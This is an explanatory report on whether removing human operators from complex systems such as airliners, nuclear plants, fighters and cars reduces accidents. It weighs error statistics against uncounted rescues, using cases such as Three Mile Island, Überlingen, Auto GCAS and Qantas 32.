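# Does Removing People from Complex Systems Reduce Error?

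## Human error, automation and the ways of removing people

Engineers have long argued that people cause most accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, power stations and weapons, and that machines should therefore replace them. Others answer that people also prevent accidents, because they notice problems and improvise solutions in ways that machines cannot.

The operator is the person who runs a system while it works, such as a pilot, a driver, a control-room worker or a member of a weapons crew. Automation is a machine doing a task that a person did or could do, whether the machine is a thermostat or a model that has learned to drive from recorded examples. Removal means running a system with no operator able to act in time. Designers and maintenance staff remain, and so may people who help from a distance, so removing the operator does not necessarily remove human error.

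### Complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, describes two properties that make a system hard to run safely. The first is complex interaction, in which a fault can travel along a route that nobody had in mind, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. Perrow calls an assembly line linear, because a breakdown in the middle has no unexpected effect on a breakdown near the end. The US health agency AHRQ describes a complex system as one in which no single operator can immediately foresee what a given action will do.

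The second property is coupling, or how little slack there is between the parts. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, its steps must come in a fixed order, and spare supplies or staff are scarce. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can find a substitute teacher or delay a bad decision. A dam is simple to understand but tightly coupled, with little chance to recover once a part fails. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argues that such systems will inevitably have a serious accident now and then, because small failures will eventually combine in a way that defeats the safeguards.

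Perrow's theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of the reactor core melted. Four things failed, three of which had failed before. The staff could easily have handled any one of the four alone, but together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived saw what was wrong. Otherwise the whole core could have melted and released large amounts of radioactivity.

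Such tangled accidents are rare, though, even in dangerous industries. Perrow classes Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical disaster and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger separately, as avoidable accidents in which designers, managers and workers made large mistakes.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In this report, a human error is an action or omission by a person that departs from what was intended or required and raises the risk of harm. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, found several definitions in use and none that everybody accepts. The choice of definition affects which actions count as errors. The operators at Three Mile Island followed their training when they cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor needed that water. Whether they erred depends on whether they are judged by their training or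 by what the reactor needed.

Safety guides in many industries sort errors into three kinds, following the psychologist James Reason. In a slip, the plan is sound but the action goes wrong, usually because attention has wandered. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, an industrial briefing note, gives the example of a worker who means to close circuit breaker A but closes the identical breaker B beside it. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step. *What do family physicians consider an error?* notes in its review of medical definitions that lapses are more internal than slips. A bystander may therefore not notice one.

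A mistake is a fault in the plan, where the person does the wrong thing believing it is right. The safety guidance *CRM Human Failure* gives the example of an operator who misinterprets the sound of a machine breaking down and fails to switch it off.

These kinds of error call for different remedies. According to the same guidance, more training alone will not eliminate slips and lapses. The reason is that they happen on very routine tasks, which people do on "auto-pilot", as *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from the Irish safety authority (HSA), puts it. Standard layouts for controls help, and giving the routine task to a machine, which does not get bored, plausibly helps too. Automation is less promising for preventing mistakes, because the people who program a machine can also choose the wrong plan.

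### Skill, rule and knowledge

Reason built his account of error on earlier work by Jens Rasmussen, a researcher at a Danish atomic-energy laboratory. Rasmussen had helped design a reactor control room and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). In *Skills, Rules and Knowledge* (1983), he distinguished three levels at which a practised person works. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious attention, like riding a bicycle. At the rule-based level, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule or procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no stored rule applies. The person then has to form an explicit goal, reason from a mental model of how the system works, and test possible plans against that model.

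Rasmussen illustrated skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behavior with a single flow meter on a control panel. An operator holding the flow at a set value uses skill, watching the needle and correcting each deviation much as a driver keeps to a lane. The same operator may also read the needle by rules. If the valve is open and the flow is off its set value, the operator adjusts the flow; if the valve is closed and the meter still shows a flow, the operator recalibrates the meter. If the recalibrated meter still shows a flow through the closed valve, no rule applies. The operator then has to reason about how fluid moves through the pipes, and may conclude that there is a leak.

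Moving up a level is hard, particularly under pressure. Rasmussen quotes the Three Mile Island operators' testimony to Congress. One said that the instruments suited the emergencies the designers had anticipated but could mislead an operator in others. The crew were looking for a rule that nobody had written, and another operator said they were still trying to work out which procedure to follow.

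The three levels also help to explain what automation tends to take over. Rasmussen observed that many technical systems already ran their planned functions without human intervention but still needed staff to cope with "badly structured and probably unforeseen states of affairs". Machines took the work that someone could specify in advance, which left people with the work where mistakes are most likely and good ideas are most valuable.

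### The Fitts list

Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. According to the professional society HFES, psychologists usually start from the system's goal, work backwards to the conditions the system must satisfy, and predict whether a person or a machine will meet each condition more reliably and cheaply.

The classic aid for deciding which tasks to give to people and which to machines comes from a plan for research on American air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) lists the abilities in which people appeared to surpass "present-day machines" and those in which machines appeared to surpass people.

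| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
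| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some entries on the list rested on measurement. Pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft by instruments, and an autopilot would have been much quicker. Others rested on everyday observation, such as people's ability to recognise their own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust. No instrument in 1951 was that versatile. Fitts and colleagues admitted that some of their statements were "little better than informed opinions", and they qualified the list of human advantages by saying that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build. They were right to do so, because no machine of the time could perform induction, and a learned model now does roughly that when it draws a general pattern from examples.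 Later critics objected to the whole idea of comparing people and machines item by item.

The psychologists concluded from their lists that people were poor monitors, likely to grow bored and inattentive when they had little to do, and that "machines should monitor" people and stop them from making dangerous mistakes. They also warned that automatic equipment would not end human error, since people would still have to maintain and calibrate it, and a calibration error can do as much harm as an error at the controls.

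### Stages of automation and four arrangements

A machine can take over part of a task or all of it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In the flow meter example, a sensor might take the reading and a program might work out that the reading is inconsistent with a closed valve, while a person still decides whether to shut off the pump and presses the button.

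The stages refined an older ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, on which more automation always meant less human control. Sheridan later remarked, in a comment that STS Roundtable reproduces, that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Knowing which stages are automated, and whether anyone can still step in, is more useful than knowing how much of the system is automated.

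On that last point there are four arrangements to keep apart.

- Manual control: the operator decides and acts, perhaps with instruments that gather and analyse information and with powered controls.
- Supervisory control: the machine acts, while a person monitors it and may step in. The moment when that person assumes control is the takeover.
- Remote help: nobody on the spot can take control, but a person elsewhere can advise the machine or give it instructions.
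- No operator: the machine runs alone, usually within an operating domain, meaning the places and conditions in which it has approval to work.

Systems with remote help are harder to classify. A remote person counts as an operator if they can act in time to control the system, regardless of distance. Someone who can guide a stopped car around roadworks, but cannot brake a moving one before it hits something, is a helper, so the car counts as an instance of removal. A remote pilot who flies an aircraft continuously over a fast link is an operator.

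Supervisory control relies on a person to take over in an emergency, but an idle monitor tends not to follow the situation beforehand. Fitts and colleagues pointed out in 1951 that a monitor who has not followed the situation cannot decide intelligently, and Lisanne Bainbridge later made this problem famous as one of the "ironies of automation". An accident under supervisory control is therefore poor evidence about what would happen with no operator, or with one who had been flying or driving the whole time.

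### An account with three terms

All this allows a more exact statement of the question. Take the same amount of the same work, done once with an operator and once without. With an operator, accidents come from two sources: the operator's own errors, and other hazards that the operator fails to stop. Without one, accidents come from all those other hazards, including the ones that the operator used to stop, together with any errors that the new arrangement brings in. Subtracting the first total from the second gives:

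change in accidents = new errors + lost rescues − operator errors removed

Each term is a number of accidents, and removal makes the system safer if the result is negative.

"Operator errors removed" counts the accidents that happen only because an operator erred. It includes wrongful overrides, in which an operator causes harm by intervening while the automation is acting correctly. The statistics that people usually quote in favour of removal concern only this term. Xiao and colleagues cite estimates that human failure is responsible for 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry. These figures may overstate the term, because they can include errors by people other than operators and because, as Perrow complains, investigators tend to blame operators first. Removing operators also leaves some of their errors in place, because designers who share the false belief that misled an operator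 will write it into the software.

A rescue is an operator's action that prevents an accident the automation would not have prevented. "Lost rescues" are the accidents that happen once nobody is there to perform one. They are hard to count because a successful rescue leaves no accident to record. Fitts and colleagues mention automatic telephone exchanges that broke down completely when a disaster overloaded them. They report that informed people thought human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. This evidence is weak because, as is typical with lost rescues, it depends on someone's judgment of what would have happened otherwise.

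"New errors" are accidents that the new arrangement introduces. They include faults in maintenance and setting up, bad advice from remote helpers, and designer errors, which are mistakes built into a system by the people who specify, program, train or test it. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes a wind-shear warning on the DC-9 that stayed silent for seven seconds while the flaps were moving. In July 1994 an aircraft met severe wind shear near the ground at Charlotte, North Carolina, while its flaps were moving, and crashed. Automation that leaves the operator in place can also add errors. An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 after its crew selected a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The two settings looked very similar on the display.

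Whether removing operators reduces accidents depends heavily on how many accidents they had been preventing. Suppose a hypothetical system has 100 accidents a year, operator error causes 80 of them, and removing the operators would introduce 15 new ones. If the operators had been preventing 30 accidents a year, removing them changes the total by 15 + 30 − 80, a fall of 35. If they had been preventing 70, the total rises by 5, even though they caused four in every five of the original accidents. The accident record before the removal would look the same in both cases.

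Counting accidents also gives a dented bumper the same weight as a reactor meltdown, so the same calculation is needed for deaths or damage, and the result may differ. A common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many machines fail together, adds little to the number of accidents in most years but could greatly increase the harm in one.

The three positions in the dispute amount to different views of these terms. Those who would remove the operator believe that operator errors are numerous and that new errors will become rarer, because engineers can fix a fault in every copy of the machine at once. Those who would keep the operator believe that rescues are common and that nobody has counted them properly. People who want to design operators and machines as one system doubt that the terms are fixed, since a clearer display or a better alarm can both reduce an operator's errors and increase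 the rescues.

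## The case for removing the operator

In 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber published a plan for small electric aircraft that would carry passengers over city traffic. Pilots would fly them at first, but the plan argued that the companies running the service would want "the path that realizes full autonomy as quickly as possible" in order to reach the safest way of operating. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), written for NASA, criticises that statement as an example of a wider belief in aviation that, because human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents, flying will be safer with fewer people doing it, or none.

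The argument has four steps:

- People cause most accidents.
- Their errors come from biological limits, such as tiredness and slow reactions, which training cannot remove.
- Machines do not tire, and engineers who find a fault in one can correct it in every copy.
- So a system without an operator will have fewer accidents.

Uber made this argument for air taxis. The closest existing flights, by small commercial planes and helicopters, had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million passenger miles, twice the rate for cars, and Uber wanted to reach 0.3. It attributed about half of the deaths to pilot error in Alaska, where pilots had flown into the ground, hit other aircraft or lost control. Uber argued that fairly simple automation could prevent such accidents, and that this automation would develop in stages into full autonomy as regulators saw statistics showing that it was safer than human pilots.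 The plan therefore left room for evidence, although Uber plainly expected the evidence to favor autonomy. Uber also had a commercial reason to remove the pilot, who takes up one of the seats in a two-seat aircraft.

### What the error statistics count

The best-known aviation figure comes from Boeing's yearly summary of commercial jet accidents. Until the mid-2000s, the summary listed primary causes, and each year Boeing attributed between 55% and 80% of accidents with a known cause to the flight crew. It assigned each accident one primary cause, which it took from the investigating authority. The other categories were aircraft, weather, maintenance, airport or air traffic control, and miscellaneous. If an engine failed and the crew then mishandled the failure, Boeing counted the accident under either the crew or the aircraft, but not both.

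Other versions of the figure use a looser test. Wilson (2016), in *Inadvertent Errors*, reports that crew error was "implicated" in 70% to 80% of civilian and military flying accidents, depending on the sector, but this can include accidents that had several other causes.

Crew error's share of accidents can also rise while the number of errors stays the same. Imagine an industry with 60 accidents a year from mechanical failure and 40 from crew error. If better engines cut the mechanical accidents to 10, the crews' share doubles from 40% to 80%, even though they still cause 40 accidents a year. Something like this probably happened in aviation, where engines and airframes became much more reliable over the decades that Boeing's figures cover.

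Between 2005 and 2007, investigators working for NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, carefully examined 5,470 crashes in which at least one light vehicle had to be towed away. For each crash, they identified the event that made it unavoidable, such as a car drifting across the centre line, and chose a single "critical reason" for that event. NHTSA published the totals in 2015, weighted to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. The investigators assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%. They could not determine it in the remaining 2%.

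NHTSA also broke down the drivers' share by type of error. About 41% were recognition errors, such as inattention or failing to look properly. Another 33% were decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging a gap. Poor handling of the car made up 11%, and failures to act made up 7%, mostly because the driver had fallen asleep. These proportions support the case for removal more than the headline figure does, because a computer does not become inattentive or fall asleep.

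NHTSA warned that the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events, and that it is not intended as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. People who quote the 94% usually omit this warning. Suppose a car with worn tyres comes round a badly marked bend and the driver brakes too late. The method requires one critical reason, which is likely to be the late braking.

### Limits that training does not remove

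Even if the percentages overstate the point, people make a great many errors at the controls, and proponents of removal say this will not change. They find good support in Wilson, who teaches aviation psychology and says that most pilot errors are inadvertent and come from normal limits of perception, attention, memory and decision-making. Deliberate harm is much rarer, with suicide accounting for fewer than 0.3% of 2,758 fatal American civil accidents over ten years.

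In Wilson's examples, trained professionals make mistakes that anyone might make. In 1989 a controller at Kuala Lumpur cleared a Boeing 747 to "descend two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The crew heard "to four zero zero", descended towards 400 feet and hit a hill, killing all four people aboard. In 2013 the crew of another 747, bound for an air force base in Kansas, landed at night at a small airport 15 kilometres to the north because they mistook its runway for the right one. A digital message giving the altitude as a number would have prevented the first confusion, and a satellite position would have prevented the second.

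People also make errors of judgment. Some private pilots flying by sight continue into cloud, where they can no longer tell which way is up. In the United States in 2012, about 95% of the resulting accidents were fatal, compared with fewer than 18% of all accidents in private and other non-airline flying. Wilson attributes some of these decisions to overconfidence and a reluctance to abandon a plan.

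Wilson starts from the same facts but concludes that, because errors are inevitable, airlines should train crews to catch and correct them with checklists, call-outs and cross-checking. Proponents of removing the operator would answer that the same tired, distractible people who make the errors also have to do the cross-checking.

The most recent evidence on these limits concerns fatigue. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, commissioned a survey that ran from August 4 to September 7, 2026. According to AVweb (2026), about 7,200 pilots in 32 countries took part, and 76.8% reported at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. A microsleep is an involuntary sleep of a few seconds that can happen with the eyes open.

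The 76.8% covers everyone who ticked at least one item on a list that included brief unintended sleep, head nodding and difficulty staying alert, according to EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026), so the grouped answers do not show how many pilots actually slept. The pilots also reported their own symptoms and chose whether to take part, so exhausted pilots may well have been more likely to respond. The ECA has an interest in the result because it is campaigning for stricter rules on fatigue. A survey described in ETSC's *Survey raises concerns over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (2023) found almost the same proportion, 75%, which suggests that the result is stable but does not show that it is representative.

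Other answers are harder to attribute to how the questions were worded. About 52% of the pilots said they had flown while too fatigued to work at least once in the previous three months, and 24.2% said that when fatigue made them unfit for duty, they usually flew anyway without reporting it. *Fatigue and the Flight Deck*, from Malta's accident investigators (BAAI), cites an estimate that crew fatigue accounts for 15% to 20% of commercial aviation accidents.

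A second pilot is the standard protection against one pilot's lapse, but in an extreme case in January 2024, both pilots were asleep at once on a Batik Air flight to Jakarta with 153 passengers. The Straits Times' *3 in 4 pilots report dozing off or fighting sleep while flying* reports that the first officer, who had month-old twins at home, fell asleep while the captain was taking a rest. The captain woke about 28 minutes after the first officer's last radio call, found the aircraft off course and woke the first officer, and they landed safely.

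The survey also gives a reason to doubt that human limits are simply biological. About 40% of pilots at Spanish airlines said they regularly flew while fatigued, compared with 10% at British ones, according to The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds*. Both groups presumably need the same amount of sleep, so if the gap is real, much of it must come from rosters and from how managers treat pilots who report tiredness. An airline can change both without replacing its pilots.

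### Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet over the German town of Überlingen. Each carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance device that exchanges signals with the other aircraft's device and calls out instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

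Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, a copilot pointed out that the command was to climb, but the controller repeated the instruction to descend and the crew went on descending. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people aboard both.

For proponents of removal, this is close to an ideal example. The automation had detected the danger and computed a correct solution, which failed because one of the two crews did not follow it. An autopilot connected to TCAS would have climbed. Airbus later built such a mode, which flies the avoidance manoeuvre without waiting for the pilot.

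The official investigation by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, listed more causes. It named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against TCAS as the immediate ones. As underlying causes, it cited incomplete and partly contradictory international rules on how crews should respond to TCAS commands, and a Swiss air traffic company that had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night. Maintenance work had also disabled a visual warning on the controller's screen and the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the collision coming could not get through.

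The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by impact, so if the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level, they would have passed above it. The planes collided only because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Removing both crews would have prevented that, and so would a clear rule that TCAS outranks the controller, which the international aviation authorities added to their procedures the following year.

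### A system that takes the controls

TCAS gives commands for the pilot to carry out, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16 fighters in late 2014, flies the aircraft itself.

Automatic ground collision avoidance systems are designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a sound aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* quotes Air Force statistics that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. One reason is that a hard turn drains blood from the pilot's head and can cause unconsciousness within seconds, after which the pilot's training is of no use.

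Auto GCAS continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it deliberately waits until the last moment at which it can still avoid the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. According to Air Combat Command, the system should activate only when the aircraft would otherwise crash, because fighter pilots often have good reason to fly low and would not tolerate a machine that kept interfering. The pilot can also override it.

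Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop Auto GCAS, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Neither source dates its total, and the number is probably higher by now. Popular Science describes two pilots who blacked out over the same test range in Nevada, one in January and one in July. Auto GCAS took over about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to complete it, and the Air Force Safety Center credits the system with saving their lives.

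These saves are much better evidence than the percentages, because with an accident statistic someone has to guess what would have happened without the operator. In these saves, the pilot was in effect absent, the aircraft was heading for the ground, and the machine pulled it up.

But they are evidence for an arrangement in which a pilot flies and a machine takes over when the pilot fails. In the earlier equation, Auto GCAS reduces operator errors and leaves the operator's rescues unchanged, so people who want to keep pilots can support it just as strongly. Proponents of removing the pilot answer that the blackouts happen only because a human body is in the cockpit. An aircraft with no pilot aboard can turn as hard as its wings allow, and if it hits the ground, nobody in it dies.

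### One correction for every copy

One driver's lesson from a near miss doesn't reach other drivers, but when engineers correct a program, they can install the correction permanently in every machine that runs it. This is probably the strongest argument for removal, since it implies that the machines' record will keep improving while the operators' record levels off. The pace of improvement depends on how quickly corrections arrive, and both of the systems just described show that corrections can be slow.

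TCAS had a weakness at Überlingen. Once the Tupolev was descending along with the Boeing, TCAS should have reversed the Boeing's command from a descent to a climb. The software could reverse a command in some situations, but not when two aircraft were descending together at almost the same height. European specialists had reported this flaw before the collision. A corrected version, 7.1, appeared in 2008, and European law required existing aircraft to carry it only from December 2015, more than thirteen years after the accident.

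Auto GCAS is roughly a software update on a modern F-16, which is how AFRL describes it. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so fitting it means rewiring, structural work and a new flight-control computer. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that Taiwan lost one of these aircraft at night on January 6, 2026. The pilot had radioed that a computer fault was hiding the flight path and altitude, and then that he was ejecting. Taiwan's air force asked the United States to speed up the installation, which is not expected to be complete before 2028, according to local reports. Israel is now preparing to fit the system to its F-16s, twelve years after the US Air Force began using it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

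Cars that receive software over the air can be corrected much faster than this, but a bad update would reach them just as fast.

### Whether the accident would have happened anyway

The direct objection to all the error statistics is that they don't show whether the accidents would have been avoided without an operator. Investigators look for the act that turned a dangerous situation into an accident. Operators act at the end of a chain that begins with designers and runs through managers and maintenance staff, so the last act will usually be theirs. Without an operator, the machine might have done the same thing, something worse, or nothing. Holbrook and colleagues add that Uber assumes from the start that operators make flying less safe, since it counts their errors and ignores the accidents they prevent.

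In 2020, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, used about 5,000 crashes from the survey behind the 94% figure to estimate how many a driverless car would avoid if its only advantages were perceiving the road better than people do and never being drunk, drowsy or ill. They estimated that it would avoid about a third. Most of the other crashes involved choices such as speeding, wrong predictions about other road users, or clumsy attempts to swerve or brake. A driverless car would avoid those only if its makers programmed it to drive more cautiously than people choose to, and to predict and steer better than they do.

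Proponents reasonably reply that makers can program a car to keep to the speed limit on every trip, which no safety campaign has persuaded drivers to do. The one-third estimate is in that sense a minimum, because it assumes a car that sees well but otherwise drives like a hurried person.

Preventing even 34 of every 100 crashes would be a large gain, unless it were cancelled out by new errors and by crashes that a human driver would have prevented. The objection shows that 94% is the wrong number to use, but it doesn't settle whether the right number is large enough to justify removing the driver.

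Finding out whether removing operators reduces error requires running the same kind of work with and without them and comparing the records, as companies and researchers have begun to do with driverless cars. This is much harder for airlines because they have so few accidents to compare. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, at one fatal accident per ten million flights, a change in safety can take up to six years to show in the accident figures. By then the airlines will have changed thousands of other things.

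## The case for keeping the operator

Airlines have few accidents to compare, but they complete tens of millions of flights a year. People who want to keep the operator argue that those flights contain the evidence that accident files lack. An accident file records only what an operator did wrong on one flight, so it cannot show how much operators contribute to safety by what they do right on all the others.

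Holbrook and colleagues compare this with a problem from the Second World War. The Allies wanted to armour their aircraft, but armour was too heavy to put everywhere. Analysts mapped the bullet holes on the aircraft that came back and at first assumed that the armour should go where the holes clustered. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that it should go where there were no holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back. Accident investigators also see only part of the evidence, but they look almost only at failures, whereas Wald's colleagues looked only at survivors. The missing evidence can reverse the conclusion, because crews who cause most of the accidents on file may still prevent more accidents than they cause.

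### Safety-I and Safety-II

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel named the two ways of looking at the evidence Safety-I and Safety-II. Safety-I defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong. Its practitioners look for the causes of accidents and remove them, and they tend to treat people as a hazard and any variation in how people work as a threat. Safety-II defines safety as having as many things as possible go right. Its practitioners study ordinary work, assuming that it usually succeeds because people keep adjusting to conditions.

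Under Safety-I, a year without accidents leaves nothing to study, so nobody can tell which precautions worked. Safety-I and Safety-II also differ on procedures. Hollnagel's followers distinguish "work-as-imagined", the job as the rulebook describes it, from "work-as-done". Safety-I assumes that people are safest when the two match, while Safety-II assumes that no rulebook is ever complete, so people have to interpret and adapt it. American aviation law is partly consistent with Safety-II, since it allows a captain to break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires.

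Holbrook and colleagues illustrate the gap with an earlier study, led by their co-author Michael Stewart, of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports. Major airports publish arrival routes that set a ground path and the heights at which aircraft should pass certain points. Only 12.4% of the flights fully followed these routes, even with an allowance of 300 feet in height and a mile to either side.

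The figure shows that a program that only flew the published arrivals would not do the job that crews and controllers do now, but it doesn't show that the deviations made anyone safer. Some crews were probably avoiding storms, but others may have been taking a shortcut that a controller offered to save time, and the flight tracks don't show which crews were doing which.

Safety-II is also a decision about what to study, and it doesn't establish that people's adjustments do more good than harm. The Tupolev crew at Überlingen were adapting when they followed the controller instead of TCAS. Holbrook and colleagues accept that a good decision can end badly and a poor one can end well. They treat Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary. They also want researchers to record what operators do before anyone knows how the flight ends.

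### What crews do on ordinary flights

To collect some of the missing evidence, the NASA team interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at an American airport and asked each to describe an unexpected event during routine work. The team sorted the answers under four abilities taken from Hollnagel: anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning.

Most of what the pilots described was undramatic. They slowed early because the aircraft ahead was slow, or prepared an alternative plan before they needed one. They judged how experienced or stressed other crews were from their voices on the radio. Pilots who had hit a bird announced it on the shared frequency. This took effort and did not directly help their own flight, but it warned the aircraft behind and let controllers alert other pilots and airport staff.

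The team also looked for such behaviour in flight recordings and found flights on which the crew had reset the target speed or slowed the descent early, and so avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet. The recordings show what the crews did, but only the pilots could explain why.

These accounts show that crews prevent trouble in ways that accident files don't record. They don't show how often, because the researchers didn't ask, and because people asked about handling the unexpected are inclined to tell stories that end well. Several of the crews' habits, such as slowing down early, also look easy to automate.

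Better evidence on frequency comes from the 2013 *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, produced by American regulators, industry and researchers. The report draws on 9,155 normal flights watched by trained observers in the cockpit. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally planned and programmed it. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60% of flights, and an aircraft malfunction on 20%.

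The group concluded that the aviation system relies on pilots to handle such problems. For example, some of the holding patterns stored in aircraft databases are wrong, and pilots are expected to check them. The group also found a manual flying error in more than 60% of the accident reports it reviewed. But that percentage comes from accident files, so like the other figures, it leaves out the flights on which pilots prevented an accident.

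### 157,000 interventions for every error

Holbrook and Null's *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (2023) sets the 20% beside the familiar claim that human error contributes to up to 80% of accidents. A NASA team gives the resulting ratio in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the North American pilots' union. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's airliners made about 629,000 successful flights for every accident. The calculation is short:

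- 629,000 × 0.20 = 125,800 flights with a malfunction for every accident.
- 125,800 ÷ 0.80 = 157,250 flights with a malfunction for every accident involving human error.

The NASA team concludes that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. ALPA has an interest in the figure because it campaigns against flying airliners with fewer than two pilots. The arithmetic is sound, and the assumption that human error contributes to 80% of accidents is conservative, since a lower share would make the ratio larger.

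The weak point is the word "intervened", because a crew can intervene without preventing an accident. The observers recorded a malfunction as a threat on 20% of flights, defining a threat as something that can complicate a flight and may reduce its safety margins. A failed backup pump could qualify. The crew may have read a checklist, switched the pump off and continued to their destination, but the flight might well have landed safely if they had done nothing.

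### How many rescues are enough

The useful question is how many of the 157,250 interventions would have to be rescues for people to do more good than harm. Call that fraction f, and assume for now that removing the crew would prevent every accident involving human error and add no new errors. The earlier equation then gives, for each such accident:

change in accidents = 0 + (157,250 × f) − 1

The result is positive, meaning that removing crews makes flying more dangerous, when f exceeds 1 in 157,250, or about 0.0006%. If crews landed safely after even one malfunction in 100,000 where a machine would have failed, passengers would be safer with them aboard.

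Both assumptions favour removal. Some accidents involving an error would have happened without the error, and new automation will have faults of its own. If removal prevented only half of the error accidents, and caused new accidents equal to a fifth of the error accidents, the break-even point would fall to about 1 in 524,000.

The small fraction is less impressive than it looks, however, because the break-even rate per flight doesn't depend on how often malfunctions occur. Dividing 629,000 by 0.80 gives one error accident in about 786,000 flights, so crews break even if they rescue one flight in 786,000, whether malfunctions occur on 20% of flights or 2%. To reduce accidents overall, crews have to prevent more than they cause. The figure of 157,000 shows that they have many opportunities to do so, but it is not evidence that they do.

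Nobody has measured the fraction of flights that crews rescue, mainly because it depends on what a machine would have done in their place. Today's autopilots are a poor guide because their designers expected a pilot to be there. Many faults make the autopilot disconnect, and if taking over after a disconnection counts as a rescue, crews perform rescues routinely. The relevant comparison is with an airliner designed to fly without a crew, and none is in service.

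Sample size is a further obstacle. Malfunctions on 20% of 9,155 flights come to about 1,830. If crews were exactly at the break-even point, observers would expect about 0.01 rescues in the whole sample. A study of that size could detect rescues if they happened in, say, one of every 200 malfunctions, but it could not distinguish a rate just above break-even from zero. Researchers could replay recorded malfunctions in a simulator with the automation alone, which would at least remove the thousands of cases where the crew made no difference.

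### Qantas 32

Individual cases can show what a rescue involves. On 4 November 2010, a Qantas Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people aboard. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the report of Australia's transport accident investigators, traces the failure to an oil pipe that the engine's manufacturer had machined with one wall too thin. Fragments of the disc went through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires. The aircraft lost some of its hydraulic power, braking and flight controls, and could no longer dump fuel.

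The warning display then produced one message after another, each with a procedure to follow. The aviation safety site SKYbrary cites this flight in *Cockpit Automation* as a case in which normally simple information can swamp a crew. The overload caused at least one error. When the cabin crew used the emergency call to report the damage, the pilots mistook the horn for another system warning and cancelled it.

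Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit because two senior captains were aboard for a training check. The crew decided that the aircraft was controllable and flew a holding pattern for about 50 minutes while they worked through the messages. One pilot walked back into the cabin and saw fuel streaming from the wing. When more messages about the fuel system appeared, the crew decided not to transfer any more fuel between tanks because they could not tell which parts of the system were intact. A program that carried out each procedure as it came up might have kept transferring fuel.

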